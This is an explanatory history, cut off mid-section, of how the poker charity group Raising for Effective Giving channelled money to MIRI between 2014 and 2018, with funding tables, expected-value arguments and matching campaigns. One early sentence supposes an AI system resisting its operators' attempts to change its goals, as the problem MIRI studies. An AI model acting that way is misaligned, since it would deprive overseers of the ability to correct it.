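# Raising for Effective Giving's donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2014 to 2018

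## 2014 to 2016: how REG began and first sent money to MIRI

Raising for Effective Giving (REG) asks professional poker players to pledge part of their winnings to a short list of charities it judges effective. A few players and a Swiss nonprofit started it in 2014. Most of the charities fight poverty and disease or work to reduce animal suffering. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is unusual on the list because it does mathematical research on AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. REG's first recorded donation to MIRI was in the spring of 2015, and more followed up to 2018.

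Both organisations belong to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out where money and effort do the most good. MIRI is much older than REG. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013, according to the EA Forum's reference entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. By 2014 it was working on problems in decision theory, game theory and mathematical logic that its researchers thought a safe AI system would depend on. One such problem is how to design a corrigible agent, meaning one with no incentive to manipulate or resist its operators. If operators come to regret the goals they gave a system, the system has by default an incentive to stop them from changing those goals, because the change would make the goals harder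 to achieve.

MIRI ran on an average of roughly $1 million a year in the five years to 2014, according to its January 2016 post *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes*. In 2015, two public fundraising drives brought in about three quarters of its income, and the 175 people who donated that December gave about $2,000 each on average. MIRI began 2016 with six full-time researchers, and a share of one large poker prize was a useful donation for an organisation of that size.

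### The founding of REG

REG began on 3 July 2014 in Las Vegas, during the World Series of Poker, an annual series of tournaments whose Main Event decides the world champion. Accounts of who founded it differ, but most include the professional poker players Liv Boeree, Igor Kurganov and Philipp Gruissem. Some add REG's parent organisation, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), as the fourth founder, while the EA Forum's *Raising for Effective Giving* instead lists a fourth poker player, Stefan Huber. *Poker Players Use Science To Effectively Give To Charities* (Goldstein, 2014), from the American public radio network NPR, credited Boeree and a Swiss philosopher, Adriano Mannino, "along with a few other people".

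These accounts are probably all compatible, since more than four people could have helped launch REG. The name Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) is wrong for 2014, though, when REG's parent was GBS Switzerland, an association in Basel. GBS Switzerland transferred its activities and funds to EAF only in November 2015, according to EAF's transparency page. GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose recommendations REG partly followed, described REG at the time as a project of GBS Switzerland.

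Mannino, a philosopher, had been arguing in public that some charities do far more good per dollar than others, and Swiss newspapers had objected that ranking good works was cold. According to Goldstein's report, Mannino sought out poker players because they had money and were comfortable with ranking things. Boeree, a poker professional who had once won a $1.6 million prize, had meanwhile been asking other professionals what they were contributing to the world. Mutual friends introduced the two, and Boeree was convinced after they had dinner in Switzerland.

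Members promised at least 2% of their winnings and wore a patch with REG's initials at the table. The 2% applies to gross winnings, before subtracting entry fees for tournaments that paid nothing. GiveWell reported REG's estimate that this comes to between 5% and 10% of net income. REG had 87 members by late 2014, but any one of them could still give little. Boeree, for example, told Goldstein that she had won nothing to give away since the launch.

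The charities in Goldstein's report provide deworming medicine and malaria bed nets, and the main test he describes is how much money it takes to save a life. The report does not mention AI. It is hard to see how MIRI could have passed that test, and REG made a separate case for it.

REG cost little to run. GBS Switzerland and a sister association, Effective Altruism Switzerland, together put about 48,000 Swiss francs into it in 2014 and 75,000 in 2015. The Effective Altruism Foundation's (EAF's) allocations to REG for 2016, together with earmarked gifts and other income, came to about 235,000 francs. REG was later less clearly separate from EAF's other fundraising. EAF's *Annual Review 2017* lists it under a wider "Philanthropy" project, alongside a tax-exempt donation service and advice for major donors, so a large gift made through EAF in those years did not necessarily originate with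 a poker player.

### Three routes from the poker table to MIRI

In the simplest case, a player who has pledged a percentage of their winnings wins a tournament, pays that share to REG's parent organisation and names the charities that should receive it. The parent then passes the money on as a grant. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation, donors in 2014 could specify the charities they wanted to support, and the board fulfilled every such wish; grants of this kind made up 62% of the money the two Swiss associations handled that year. MIRI receives the transfer from Switzerland and would record it under REG's name rather than the player's. MIRI's *Top Contributors* has an entry of this sort, for $204,167 from "Raising for Effective Giving", with no player named.

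A player could also keep the pledge by paying MIRI directly, in which case MIRI would record the player as the donor and might never learn of REG's part in the gift. Americans had a tax reason to do this. In *My Cause Selection*, Dickens (2015) advised readers in the United States who wanted a tax deduction for supporting REG itself to give to GiveWell and ask it to forward the money. MIRI is an American charity, so American players could give to it directly instead of sending the money through REG in Basel.

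In the second route, REG persuades a poker company to give, and the company decides the amount. MIRI's records name the company as the donor if it pays MIRI directly, or REG if the money goes through REG's accounts. REG was trying something similar by late 2015. In the follow-up post *More on REG's Room for More Funding*, Dickens (2015) reported a partnership with King's Casino to collect donations from poker tournaments, and called the model less explored but promising enough to try. The post gives no amounts or recipients.

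The third route is a matching campaign, in which sponsors promise to add a dollar for each dollar that others give, up to a limit. Suppose REG organises one for MIRI, and a member of the public gives $1,000, which a sponsor matches. MIRI receives $2,000, but if both donors pay it directly, REG won't appear on MIRI's contributor list, even though it may have found the sponsor, set the terms and advertised the campaign. REG would be listed only if the sponsor's money passed through it, and then only for the matching $1,000.

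### The first gifts

REG's best-known early gift came from Martin Jacobson, a member who won the Main Event and its $10 million prize in November 2014. He gave $250,000 through REG, 2.5% of the prize and a little over the minimum pledge. Another member, Jorryt van Hoof, finished third.

Almost certainly none of Jacobson's money went to MIRI. The figures below, in thousands of dollars, cover REG's first four quarters. Dickens took them from the reports REG published on the money it had moved.

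| Recipient | Jul–Sep 2014 | Oct–Dec 2014 | Jan–Mar 2015 | Apr–Jun 2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBS Switzerland | 18 | 126 | 4 | 30 | 178 |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Vegetarian advocacy | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Less conventional animal groups | 0 | 25 | 0 | 20 | 45 |
| MIRI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53 | 53 |
| Other, mostly GiveWell's top charities | 20 | 93 | 53 | 50 | 216 |
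| Total | 38 | 369 | 57 | 153 | 617 |

Only the last quarter of 2014 has a total large enough to include the whole of a $250,000 gift. MIRI received nothing in that quarter or the next, and the poker press was already reporting by February 2015 that the full sum had been given. MIRI could have received a share only if those reports were premature and Jacobson sent a late instalment in the spring, but nothing in the figures suggests that he did.

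It is harder to tell where Jacobson's $250,000 did go, because the figures list donations by recipient, not by donor. If the whole gift fell in the last quarter of 2014, it must have been split among at least three rows of the table, since no two rows together reach $250,000 for that quarter. GBS Switzerland and the "other" charities together received $219,000, so at least $31,000 of the gift, and possibly much more, went to the animal charities. The individual charities remain unidentified.

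MIRI first received money through REG between April and June 2015, when it got $53,000. This was about a third of what REG moved that quarter and less than 9% of what it moved in its first year. GBS Switzerland, REG's parent organization, received more than three times as much over that year. The sum was still respectable for MIRI, at about a fifth of what its winter fundraisers had each raised on average over the previous five years.

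The $53,000 was money actually paid. Some fundraising groups in the movement also counted pledges to donate decades later. A donor who gave REG $5,000 in 2015 cited this difference as a reason for the gift, writing in Aceso Under Glass' *2015 donations* (2015), a personal blog post, that REG counts "only money already donated, not pledges".

MIRI might have received the money even without REG. Dickens thought this was less of a concern for REG than for other fundraisers in the effective altruism movement, because most of the players it approached had no previous involvement with the movement, and any giving they did on their own would have gone to much less effective charities. That is a good argument about poker players in general, but it is weaker for one quarter's $53,000, which could have come from a single person with a prior interest in AI. Dickens was also reassured that REG had raised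 its money for MIRI and the animal charities from a number of people over several quarters. That is true of the two causes combined, but MIRI's share all arrived in one quarter.

Dickens put REG's expenses up to mid-2015 at about $100,000, so each dollar spent on REG had produced about 53 cents for MIRI. A donor who cared only about MIRI would have done better to give to it directly. Dickens conceded this in a footnote but still recommended REG, because the other charities it raised money for were worth something too. With a dollar to MIRI set at 1, a dollar to Animal Charity Evaluators at 0.5, and a dollar to the remaining, mostly GiveWell-recommended charities at 0.1, every $10 REG spent was worth about $16 given to MIRI. A second set of weights, which favoured animal charities, gave nearly the same answer. The weights are guesses, as Dickens said, and the result depends heavily on them.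 Under the first set, MIRI's $53,000 supplies about a third of the value. Dickens nonetheless decided to give REG all of that year's donations.

There were signs that REG might send more money to MIRI. Ruairi Donnelly, REG's executive director, told Dickens privately that REG was meeting more donors who wanted to fund work on the far future, in which Dickens included AI safety, and that he hoped to direct more money there. REG was also looking beyond poker. Its staff estimated that about 70% of high-earning players had already heard of it, though many only in passing, and thought that it took personal contact to bring people in. They had begun to approach players of daily fantasy sports, a form of online betting on the performance of real athletes. One commenter on Dickens's second post doubted that this would work, because poker stars are minor celebrities who care about their image and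 know one another, while the big fantasy sports winners tend to work alone and out of public view. New York had also just declared the games illegal gambling. Donnelly, replying in the comments, was more hopeful about traders and people in finance.

It is unclear how much of this turned into money for MIRI by the end of 2016. The Effective Altruism Foundation lists reports on REG's money moved for both halves of 2016 but none for the second half of 2015. No figure for MIRI is available after June 2015, so the yearly split stops there. If MIRI's all-time total for REG includes the $53,000, about three quarters of that total came later.

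MIRI's January 2016 post reviewing the year of that first gift does not mention REG. Little can be inferred from this, because MIRI thanks its donors as a group and names only two institutions that had awarded it grants, the Future of Life Institute and a cybersecurity centre at Berkeley. The post divides the rest of the year's income into the summer drive, the December drive and about $150,000 of "other donations". If REG's $53,000 reached MIRI before the summer drive opened, it would be in that last group and make up about a third of it.

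## Why REG recommended AI alignment research, and the doubts about MIRI

MIRI cannot show how many lives it saves per dollar, so REG needed a different argument from the one it used for bed nets. It relied on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Poker players use this calculation constantly. Suppose a player has to pay $100 to stay in a hand and has a 12% chance of collecting $1,000. The player will usually lose the $100, but calling returns $120 on average, so a good player calls.

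In a podcast interview from about 2018, Boeree told the physicist Sean Carroll that effective altruists had approached poker players because of this habit. The donor behind Aceso Under Glass also thought poker players were much more open to quantitative arguments than the general public.

Boeree thinks most people misjudge very large numbers and very small probabilities. They feel only a little sadder about a million birds dying in an oil spill than about a thousand, and they treat a 10% chance as if it were zero. Poker at least trains players to take small probabilities seriously. She said her excitement during a hand now roughly follows her odds of winning it.

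### From small probabilities to MIRI

The case for research on global catastrophes rests on multiplying a very small probability by a very large number of people. Boeree gave Carroll the example of bioterrorism, which she said was a serious matter even at a 0.1% chance because roughly 100 billion people will live over the next century. Her figures imply 100 million expected deaths. The population figure is too high, since at present birth rates about 20 billion people will be alive at some point in the next hundred years, but that still implies 20 million expected deaths.

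More importantly, 0.1% is the chance of the catastrophe, but a donor needs to know how much a gift would reduce that chance. That reduction is far smaller and much harder to estimate.

REG's other reason was that few people funded this work. In a talk from about early 2017, *To be a better philanthropist, think like a poker player*, Boeree recommended asking whether a cause is neglected, whether the charity helps the most people per dollar, whether its results are measurable and whether it is transparent. At the time, REG raised money for about eight charities, including "a couple of research organizations" working on existential risks. Boeree called these risks very underresearched but did not name AI or MIRI.

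MIRI worked on a neglected problem, but its results were hard to measure. Boeree herself said that without measurement "we just don't really know how effective it is", and she described REG's charities as either highly effective or "projected to be" so. MIRI could only belong to the second group. Jeff Kaufman, whom Dickens quotes at length, argued that this is a serious problem for AI safety because if MIRI's researchers are wrong about which mathematics would be useful, they have no way to find out, and their work will still seem to be going well.

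Dickens gave the fullest argument for choosing MIRI over other organisations working on catastrophic risks. He argued that no other risk looked much more likely than AI, and that it was easier to find somewhere useful to give in AI. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge both said in 2015 that they were not short of money. The Future of Life Institute had just received $10 million from Elon Musk, and a large grantmaker had covered most of what it still needed. MIRI wanted more money, and its director, Nate Soares, believed it could use up to $6 million well.

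### An example with invented numbers

A hypothetical donor with $70,000 could save about ten lives through health charities in parts of sub-Saharan Africa, where Boeree put the cost of saving a life at about $7,000. The donor could instead fund AI alignment research. This example assumes that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, and that the gift would make it less likely by one chance in 10 million. All the figures except Boeree's $7,000 are made up for illustration.

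| Use of the $70,000 | Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health charities | none | none | 10 |
| Research | 1 in 10 million | 8 billion | 800 |
| Research, with the probability cut a hundredfold | 1 in 1 billion | 8 billion | 8 |
| The same, counting future generations | 1 in 1 billion | 800 billion | 800 |

Research and the health charities are equally effective at a probability of one in 800 million. Research is 80 times better at one in 10 million and slightly worse at one in a billion. Nobody has the data to determine whether a gift to MIRI falls above or below the break-even point. Poker is a poor guide here because players learn what a 12% chance feels like over thousands of hands, and nobody has comparable experience with AI catastrophes. Boeree conceded to Carroll that she is less well calibrated away from the table.

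Counting future generations justifies the research, but too easily. Ball (2021), in *My expected value is bigger than yours*, quotes a Vox journalist who spent a weekend at Google with effective altruists. They argued that even a minuscule reduction in AI risk beats fighting poverty, because 10^52 people might live in the future. With that many lives, a donor could start from the one-in-a-billion row, cut the probability a hundredfold twenty more times, and still find research the better gift. The journalist objected that "you could use this logic to defend just about anything". This is a good objection to counting 10^52 future people, but a much weaker one against someone who counts only people alive today and has some reason to think the probability is not tiny.

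Carl Shulman, a researcher, commented on Dickens's post and described a compromise that GiveWell's staff had sometimes used. They asked whether a decision would still look right if the whole future of civilisation were worth only five or ten times as much as a century of today's world. Under such a limit the future still counts for more than the present, but the probability matters again, and a donor has to ask whether MIRI does its work well.

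### EAF and the prevention of extreme suffering

REG's parent organisation, the Effective Altruism Foundation, had a different reason to care about AI. It wrote in 2017 that it wanted a world without extreme suffering and paid special attention to "s-risks", future scenarios involving vast amounts of suffering. It thought preventing them should have priority, particularly when they involved new technologies.

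Giving priority to preventing suffering could favour MIRI or count against it. An AI system with the wrong goals might cause enormous suffering, which alignment research might prevent. But if the research only makes humanity more likely to survive, it also makes a very large future population more likely, and some of those people or animals might suffer terribly. A donor who mainly wants to prevent suffering would therefore care a great deal about an AI system's values, and not only about whether humans kept control of it.

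EAF's *Annual Review 2017* does not connect this priority with the money REG raised for MIRI. It lists PokerStars' gift to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute under REG's results, and covers s-risks under those of the Foundational Research Institute, another EAF project. EAF did have some contact with MIRI's field, as it helped pay for a workshop on reliable AI organised by MIRIxZürich, where one of the Foundational Research Institute's staff lectured.

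Boeree's reasoning was closer to the usual argument against extinction. She told Carroll that extinction would be a tragedy because of the lost potential and the possibly very happy lives that would never be lived. When Carroll mentioned people who think humanity ought to die out, she guessed that they were "extreme negative utilitarians", who prioritize reducing suffering over everything else. EAF's vision is closer to that view than Boeree's is, although it also includes a fulfilling life for all sentient beings.

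Dickens worried that an AI system built around present human values would neglect animals and might fill the universe with the kind of suffering that wild animals endure. This made him uneasy about some projects the Future of Life Institute had funded. He was less worried about MIRI, because Soares had agreed with him that encoding current human values would be a mistake. A donor with EAF's priorities could have preferred MIRI for the same reason, but there is no sign that REG used this argument with poker players.

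### Dickens's case for funding REG instead of MIRI

Dickens thought MIRI had the strongest case for an extraordinarily high impact of any charity he considered, but he still gave to REG. REG had raised about $10 for every dollar it spent in 2014. After he weighted each charity by how much good he thought it did, the ratio fell to about 1.5 to 1, which still favoured REG.

He leaned towards AI safety but thought that spreading concern for animals might matter more, so he found it difficult to choose between MIRI and Animal Charity Evaluators. REG appealed to him mainly because it raised money for both causes, which spared him that choice. It also did better than a direct gift under either set of weights.

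The result is fragile, though. The first-year totals Dickens used give an unweighted ratio of about 6 to 1, or only 4.4 to 1 without the money that went to REG's own parent. He wrote that he would probably not give to REG if its ratio fell to 5 to 1 and it raised no more for work on the far future. If the other charities do less than about half as much good relative to MIRI as he assumed, each dollar REG spends raises donations that do less good than a dollar given to MIRI.

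Dickens deliberately kept the weights close together. He thought he could perhaps argue that MIRI was 1,000 times as effective as anything else on the list, but he did not trust such arguments enough to act on them. They were also REG's strongest case for MIRI, but a donor who trusted them would have given directly to MIRI instead of funding REG or the other charities.

*The poker pro who wants to save the world* (Zhang, 2016) reports that Boeree also thought donors should not copy the caution of poker players, and that giving everything to the one charity with the highest expected impact is more rational than splitting the money. A player who risks too much can go broke, but a single donor's gift is usually a small part of what a cause receives, so spreading it gains little. REG nevertheless offered its members charities from several causes, probably because the members disagreed about what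 mattered most.

A couple of commenters on Dickens's post doubted that REG could use more money. One pointed out that a small budget is not evidence that a charity would spend a larger one well. Another had heard second-hand that two people involved thought REG's one and a half full-time staff were enough. REG's team replied that it had about six months of reserves and wanted twelve, so that it could try new things without constantly worrying about funding. It had turned down a marketing specialist with ten years in the poker industry whom it had wanted to hire. It also wanted someone to organise charity tournaments and manage corporate partnerships, and was about to start two versions of REG outside poker without enough staff to make the most of them.

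These specific plans persuaded Dickens that REG could use about $100,000 more. He later added a note to his follow-up post saying that he no longer knew enough about REG's finances to stand by that estimate, and would not give REG more money without learning more about them. Dickens had also expected REG to win over people in similar fields about as easily as poker players, but the Effective Altruism Foundation concluded in 2017 that the original model was difficult to apply to other industries, and said it could have reached this conclusion some months earlier.

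### Open Philanthropy's doubts about the research

Dickens had reservations about MIRI too. It published most of its papers itself, other researchers rarely cited them, and few respected AI researchers had endorsed its work. One commenter on his post did not expect MIRI's researchers to do anything groundbreaking. Dickens answered that AI safety was so new that groundbreaking work did not require genius. The reply was that MIRI worked on game theory, decision theory and mathematical logic, well-developed fields in which average researchers should not expect huge breakthroughs. Neither side offered a detailed review of the research.

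Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that works with the foundation Good Ventures, reviewed MIRI's research in 2016. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, all from its "Agent Foundations" programme, the theoretical work on how a highly reliable AI system should reason. Four of them were about logical uncertainty, which is how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers reviewed each of the four written papers, and eight outside academics reviewed them as well. Daniel Dewey, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the programme.

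Most reviewers found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper was a clear exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, trains large neural networks on data.

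There are reasons to discount some of these doubts. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much longer discussions. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy called its low estimate of the programme's potential "particularly tentative".

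Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, "despite our strong reservations", mostly for reasons other than MIRI's papers. It thought it might have misjudged the research, in which case supporting it could be very valuable. MIRI had also been among the first to describe the alignment problem in detail, and might draw more technical people into the field. Part of the grant was meant to compensate for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review. But Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem.

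Like REG, Open Philanthropy accepted a high chance of failure for a small chance of something very valuable, but it was much more cautious about how much to give, and it left a large funding gap for other donors. A poker player who gave to MIRI in 2016 could be fairly sure that MIRI needed the money, but not that its research was good.

Open Philanthropy raised its support in October 2017 to $3.75 million over three years. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. Of the five results, this was the only one that outsiders had not reviewed in 2016, because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked to keep it confidential. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI safety grants by then, so a large grant to MIRI would look less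 like a special endorsement.

The new review did not persuade Open Philanthropy's other advisers, whose opinions on balance still left it sceptical. Open Philanthropy had become more confident only that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". REG's argument needed almost exactly this claim, which now had some expert support, although most of the new support came from one person. The same grant weakened REG's other premise, that MIRI was neglected, because Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, just as the largest gifts from the poker world were arriving.

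### MIRI's later view of its own research

MIRI eventually became more pessimistic than most of its critics. In late 2020 it announced that a separate line of research, begun in 2017, had largely failed. Its January 2024 strategy update put policy and public communication ahead of research, because MIRI thought that alignment research, including its own, was very unlikely to succeed before someone built AI smarter than humans. It now wants governments to agree to halt progress towards such systems. The Agent Foundations researchers left later in 2024. *Transparency and Financials* still gives MIRI's purpose as making sure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact.

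This change of direction is consistent with the doubts that Open Philanthropy's advisers had in 2016. It does not show that the poker players' gifts were poor decisions at the time, because REG's argument did not depend on the research being likely to succeed.

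## 2017 and 2018: the PokerStars gift and the matching campaigns

MIRI received its largest known sums from the poker world in 2017 and 2018. One came from a poker company, and the others came from two campaigns in which wealthy players matched the public's donations.

### The PokerStars gift

In 2017 PokerStars, the biggest online poker site, worked with REG at its two major annual tournament series, the Spring Championship of Online Poker and the World Championship of Online Poker. It gave about $230,000 in total to MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The Effective Altruism Foundation published only this combined figure. An even split would have given MIRI about $115,000.

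MIRI's share was probably well below the full amount. In its review of 2017, MIRI (2018) listed the year's largest contributions, down to $200,000 in grants from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and PokerStars is not among them. This is weak evidence, because the list may be incomplete. If PokerStars paid through REG rather than directly to MIRI, there is a tighter limit. MIRI's contributor list shows $204,167 in total from REG, and if that includes the $53,000 from 2015, at most about $151,000 can have come from PokerStars.

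REG's other corporate partner, 888poker, gave $90,000 that year, all to organisations that GiveWell recommended. REG evidently did not steer every company towards AI.

Individual players were still giving. Boeree and Kurganov won a team event at the 2017 World Series of Poker and donated half of the $273,964 prize. Ben Pollak finished third in the Main Event and gave $105,000. Some of this may have gone to MIRI, but EAF did not name the recipients. When EAF wrote its review, REG had raised just over $1 million in 2017, and EAF expected that an ongoing matching campaign might triple that figure.

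### Dan Smith and the Crowley brothers

Dan Smith, one of the most successful tournament players in the world, started that campaign in November 2016, when he asked his Twitter followers to donate to a list of eleven charities and offered to match $175,000. Some of the charities came from GiveWell's recommendations, and a few were ones that Smith said gave him "warm and fuzzy feelings". The campaign raised $1.7 million in about 40 days, according to PokerGO News' *Smith Scores Seven Figures for Charity*.

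Most of that money came from two brothers, Martin and Tom Crowley, who gave $1,050,000 between them. They were highly successful players of daily fantasy sports, a group REG had started to approach for donations in 2015. The Crowleys asked Smith whether an anonymous gift might do more good. Smith advised them to give publicly, hoping their gift would prompt someone who had a very good 2017 to donate $100,000 instead of $10,000.

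### The December 2017 match

Smith held another drive in December 2017, with the Crowleys as fellow sponsors from the start and REG as a partner. They promised to match donations dollar for dollar until noon Pacific time on 31 December, up to $1 million in total. MIRI's *End-of-the-year matching challenge!* (2017) lists ten eligible organisations. Four worked on global health and development, two on animal welfare and three on criminal justice in the United States, mostly by paying bail. MIRI was the only one working on global catastrophic risk.

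Paynter reported in the business magazine Fast Company that four of the charities were among GiveWell's top picks, and that other effective altruism researchers, such as Animal Charity Evaluators and Open Philanthropy, had vetted some of the rest. For MIRI, this presumably meant Open Philanthropy's review, which was mixed.

Donors to MIRI could give through the campaign's website, or give on MIRI's own site and email the receipt to the organisers. MIRI recommended giving on its own site, particularly for American taxpayers, because it is a tax-exempt American charity and accepted more forms of payment.

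The sponsors would match at most $300,000 in donations to MIRI. Such a ceiling stops one popular charity from using up most of a shared pool. MIRI reported that its supporters reached the ceiling within two weeks. The sponsors had apparently doubled the whole pool by 27 December, since MIRI (2017) was by then calling it the "$2 million Matching Challenge". The campaign raised $4.5 million in under three weeks, including the match. Donors gave $588,000 to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, and $416,000 to the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat.

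Smith and the Crowleys paid MIRI in bitcoin, which MIRI later valued at $295,899. This differs from the promised sum by about $4,000, perhaps only because bitcoin's price changed. The cryptocurrency boom brought MIRI several larger gifts that year, including about $764,000 from Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

MIRI wanted the money to hire around ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers, and expected its budget to rise from about $1.9 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2019. But it also said that its reserves were much more solid than before. It told long-time supporters that this "may be a better year than usual" to consider funding other projects, though it knew of none where it thought extra money would do more good. The fundraiser brought in twice its highest target of $1.25 million.

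The sponsors could see little of what their money funded, because MIRI had begun in early 2017 to keep many of its results private. The new engineers were mainly meant to work on the line of research that MIRI declared largely a failure in 2020.

### The 2018 Double Up Drive

The next campaign, the Double Up Drive, opened on 27 November 2018, Giving Tuesday, an annual day of charity appeals after American Thanksgiving. The sponsors now kept the money for long-term causes separate, offering $940,000 for eight charities working on present-day problems such as malaria, depression and factory farming, and $200,000 for two organisations focused on the long-term future. According to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review*, the two were MIRI and REG itself, and the poker professional Aaron Merchak supported their pool.

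With separate pools, sponsors could be sure that money they gave for AI would not go to a bail fund and that money they gave for malaria would not go to MIRI. In 2017, the sponsors had only limited how much MIRI could receive.

REG was an odd choice for the second pool, because most of the charities it raised money for were fighting poverty or helping animals. REG was also administering the drive. MIRI and REG drew on the same $200,000, so money used to match gifts to REG could not be used to match gifts to MIRI.

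MIRI (2018) told donors that the sponsors were Smith, Merchak, Matt Ashton and Stephen Chidwick, all professional players. Donors could again give through the drive's website or give directly to MIRI and send in the receipt, and MIRI again recommended giving directly. The sponsors' funding more than doubled while the drive was open.

| When | Source | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November | Sponsors of the eight present-day charities | $940,000 | $940,000 |
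| 27 November | Pool for MIRI and REG, with Merchak's support | $200,000 | $1,140,000 |
| Early December | An anonymous sponsor | $150,000 | $1,290,000 |
| About a week later | Tom Crowley | $1,127,000 | $2,417,000 |
| Last day | Martin Crowley | about $302,000 | about $2,719,000 |

Tom Crowley won the DraftKings World Championship, a fantasy sports tournament, after pledging half of his winnings. His money also added two recipients to the drive, the Against Malaria Foundation and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, including those from AI.

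Donors used up the whole $2.417 million a day before the 29 December deadline. Martin Crowley then offered to match all donations made on the last day. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Review of Fundraising Activities of EAF in 2018* gives the final match as $2,718,587, and Crowley's amount in the table is that figure minus $2.417 million. Including the donors' own gifts, the drive raised $5,437,174, twice the final match.

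MIRI's donors had $229,000 matched, but the pool that MIRI shared with REG held only $200,000. At least $29,000 must therefore have come from elsewhere, and more if REG's donors used any of the pool. Martin Crowley probably supplied this money on the last day, since he and Merchak are the two sponsors MIRI singled out for matching gifts to it.

No other matching scheme brought MIRI nearly as much that season. Facebook and PayPal offered $7 million in matching funds on Giving Tuesday, which donors across all charities used up in 16 seconds. Eleven of MIRI's supporters secured about $40,000 of it. Employers matched about another $62,000. MIRI's fundraiser brought in $951,817 in total, much less than the $2.5 million of the year before, partly because cryptocurrency prices had collapsed. The poker players' match fell less, from $296,000 to $229,000.

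### How MIRI thanked the players and REG

MIRI always named the players as the donors. It announced the 2017 match as an offer from Smith and the Crowleys "in partnership with" REG. In January 2018, it used nearly the same phrase when it reported a $300,000 match "from Dan, Tom, and Martin (thanks guys!)", but it did not thank REG separately. In its later review of 2017, MIRI again credited the bitcoin to the three players and mentioned REG as their partner.

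MIRI was more generous to REG after the 2018 drive. It thanked its donors, then Smith for "instigating" the drive, then the other sponsors, "especially" Merchak and Martin Crowley, for matching gifts to MIRI. It ended with "a big shout-out to REG for facilitating and administering so effectively" and thanked two people at REG, Stefan and Alfredo, by first name.

The change may mean that REG did more work in 2018, or only that MIRI was writing a longer post. REG's role was not new, since MIRI noted that it had "facilitated similar matching opportunities in years past". The Effective Altruism Foundation was equally modest about its administrative role, saying it "helped run" the drive, although it also believed that the sponsors had first learned about effective altruism through REG. MIRI treated REG as an organiser and never as the source of the matching money. None of these acknowledgements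 mentions PokerStars.

### REG and the drive after 2018

The drive continued in 2019, still under REG's name, and raised $3,421,524. Gertler (2020), in *EA Organization Updates*, reported that $640,000 of this went to the Long-Term Future Fund, the Forethought Foundation, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. MIRI was not on the list, but it could have benefited indirectly, because the Long-Term Future Fund can make grants to organisations like MIRI.

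By then, REG's parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), was losing interest in raising money for other charities. It had already put considerably less staff time into REG in 2018, when it mostly kept up important relationships and did little to find new donors. It estimated REG's expenses that year at only about $68,500. In *Our plans for 2019* (2018), EAF still expected to raise several million dollars a year for other charities, but it did not make expansion a priority.

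A year later the Effective Altruism Foundation gave two reasons for maintaining REG without expanding it. Raising money for other charities did not directly serve its main aim, which was now research on preventing extreme suffering, and REG was hard to scale further. But the foundation intended a significant percentage of the money raised to go to organisations focused on the long-term future. In March 2020 it stopped using its name in public, except for its legal entities, and its research arm became the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020).

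REG continued for a while after the change. Some time after late 2021, the Effective Altruism Foundation still listed it as an ongoing project that had advised more than 500 donors and raised over $14 million since 2014. More than $3.5 million of that was for preventing risks from emerging technologies, a category that would cover MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and others. The Effective Altruism Foundation now describes itself as "no longer active as of 2025". REG was one of its projects rather than a separate organisation, so it has probably ended too, unless someone else took it over.

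The Double Up Drive has outlasted REG's parent. By 2021 it was an independent American nonprofit, founded by Smith, and had helped raise over $18 million, according to The Life You Can Save's *You Donate. They Match. Announcing our new partnership with Double Up Drive!* (2021). That announcement, from a charity that promotes giving to fight global poverty, does not mention REG. The Double Up Drive raised $1,153,848 for ten charities in 2025 and reports a total of $29.9 million since 2014.

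There is no sign that MIRI was a recipient in any drive after 2018, though full lists of charities are not available for every year. MIRI would be a poor fit for the Double Up Drive today. The drive relies on charity evaluators and favours "highly solvable" problems, where there is good evidence that more funding saves or improves lives, and MIRI cannot offer such evidence.

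## What share of MIRI's income came through REG

Between 1% and 5% of the money MIRI received from 2014 to 2018 came through REG, or just under 7% at most. The low figure is the narrow count, which includes only money MIRI credits to REG by name on its public list of contributors. The wide count adds the matching donations that poker players made to MIRI in the December campaigns of 2017 and 2018.

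### The $204,167 on MIRI's list

MIRI credits REG with $204,167 on its contributor list of 30 April 2026. Each December match was larger than that, so the figure can't include either match in full.

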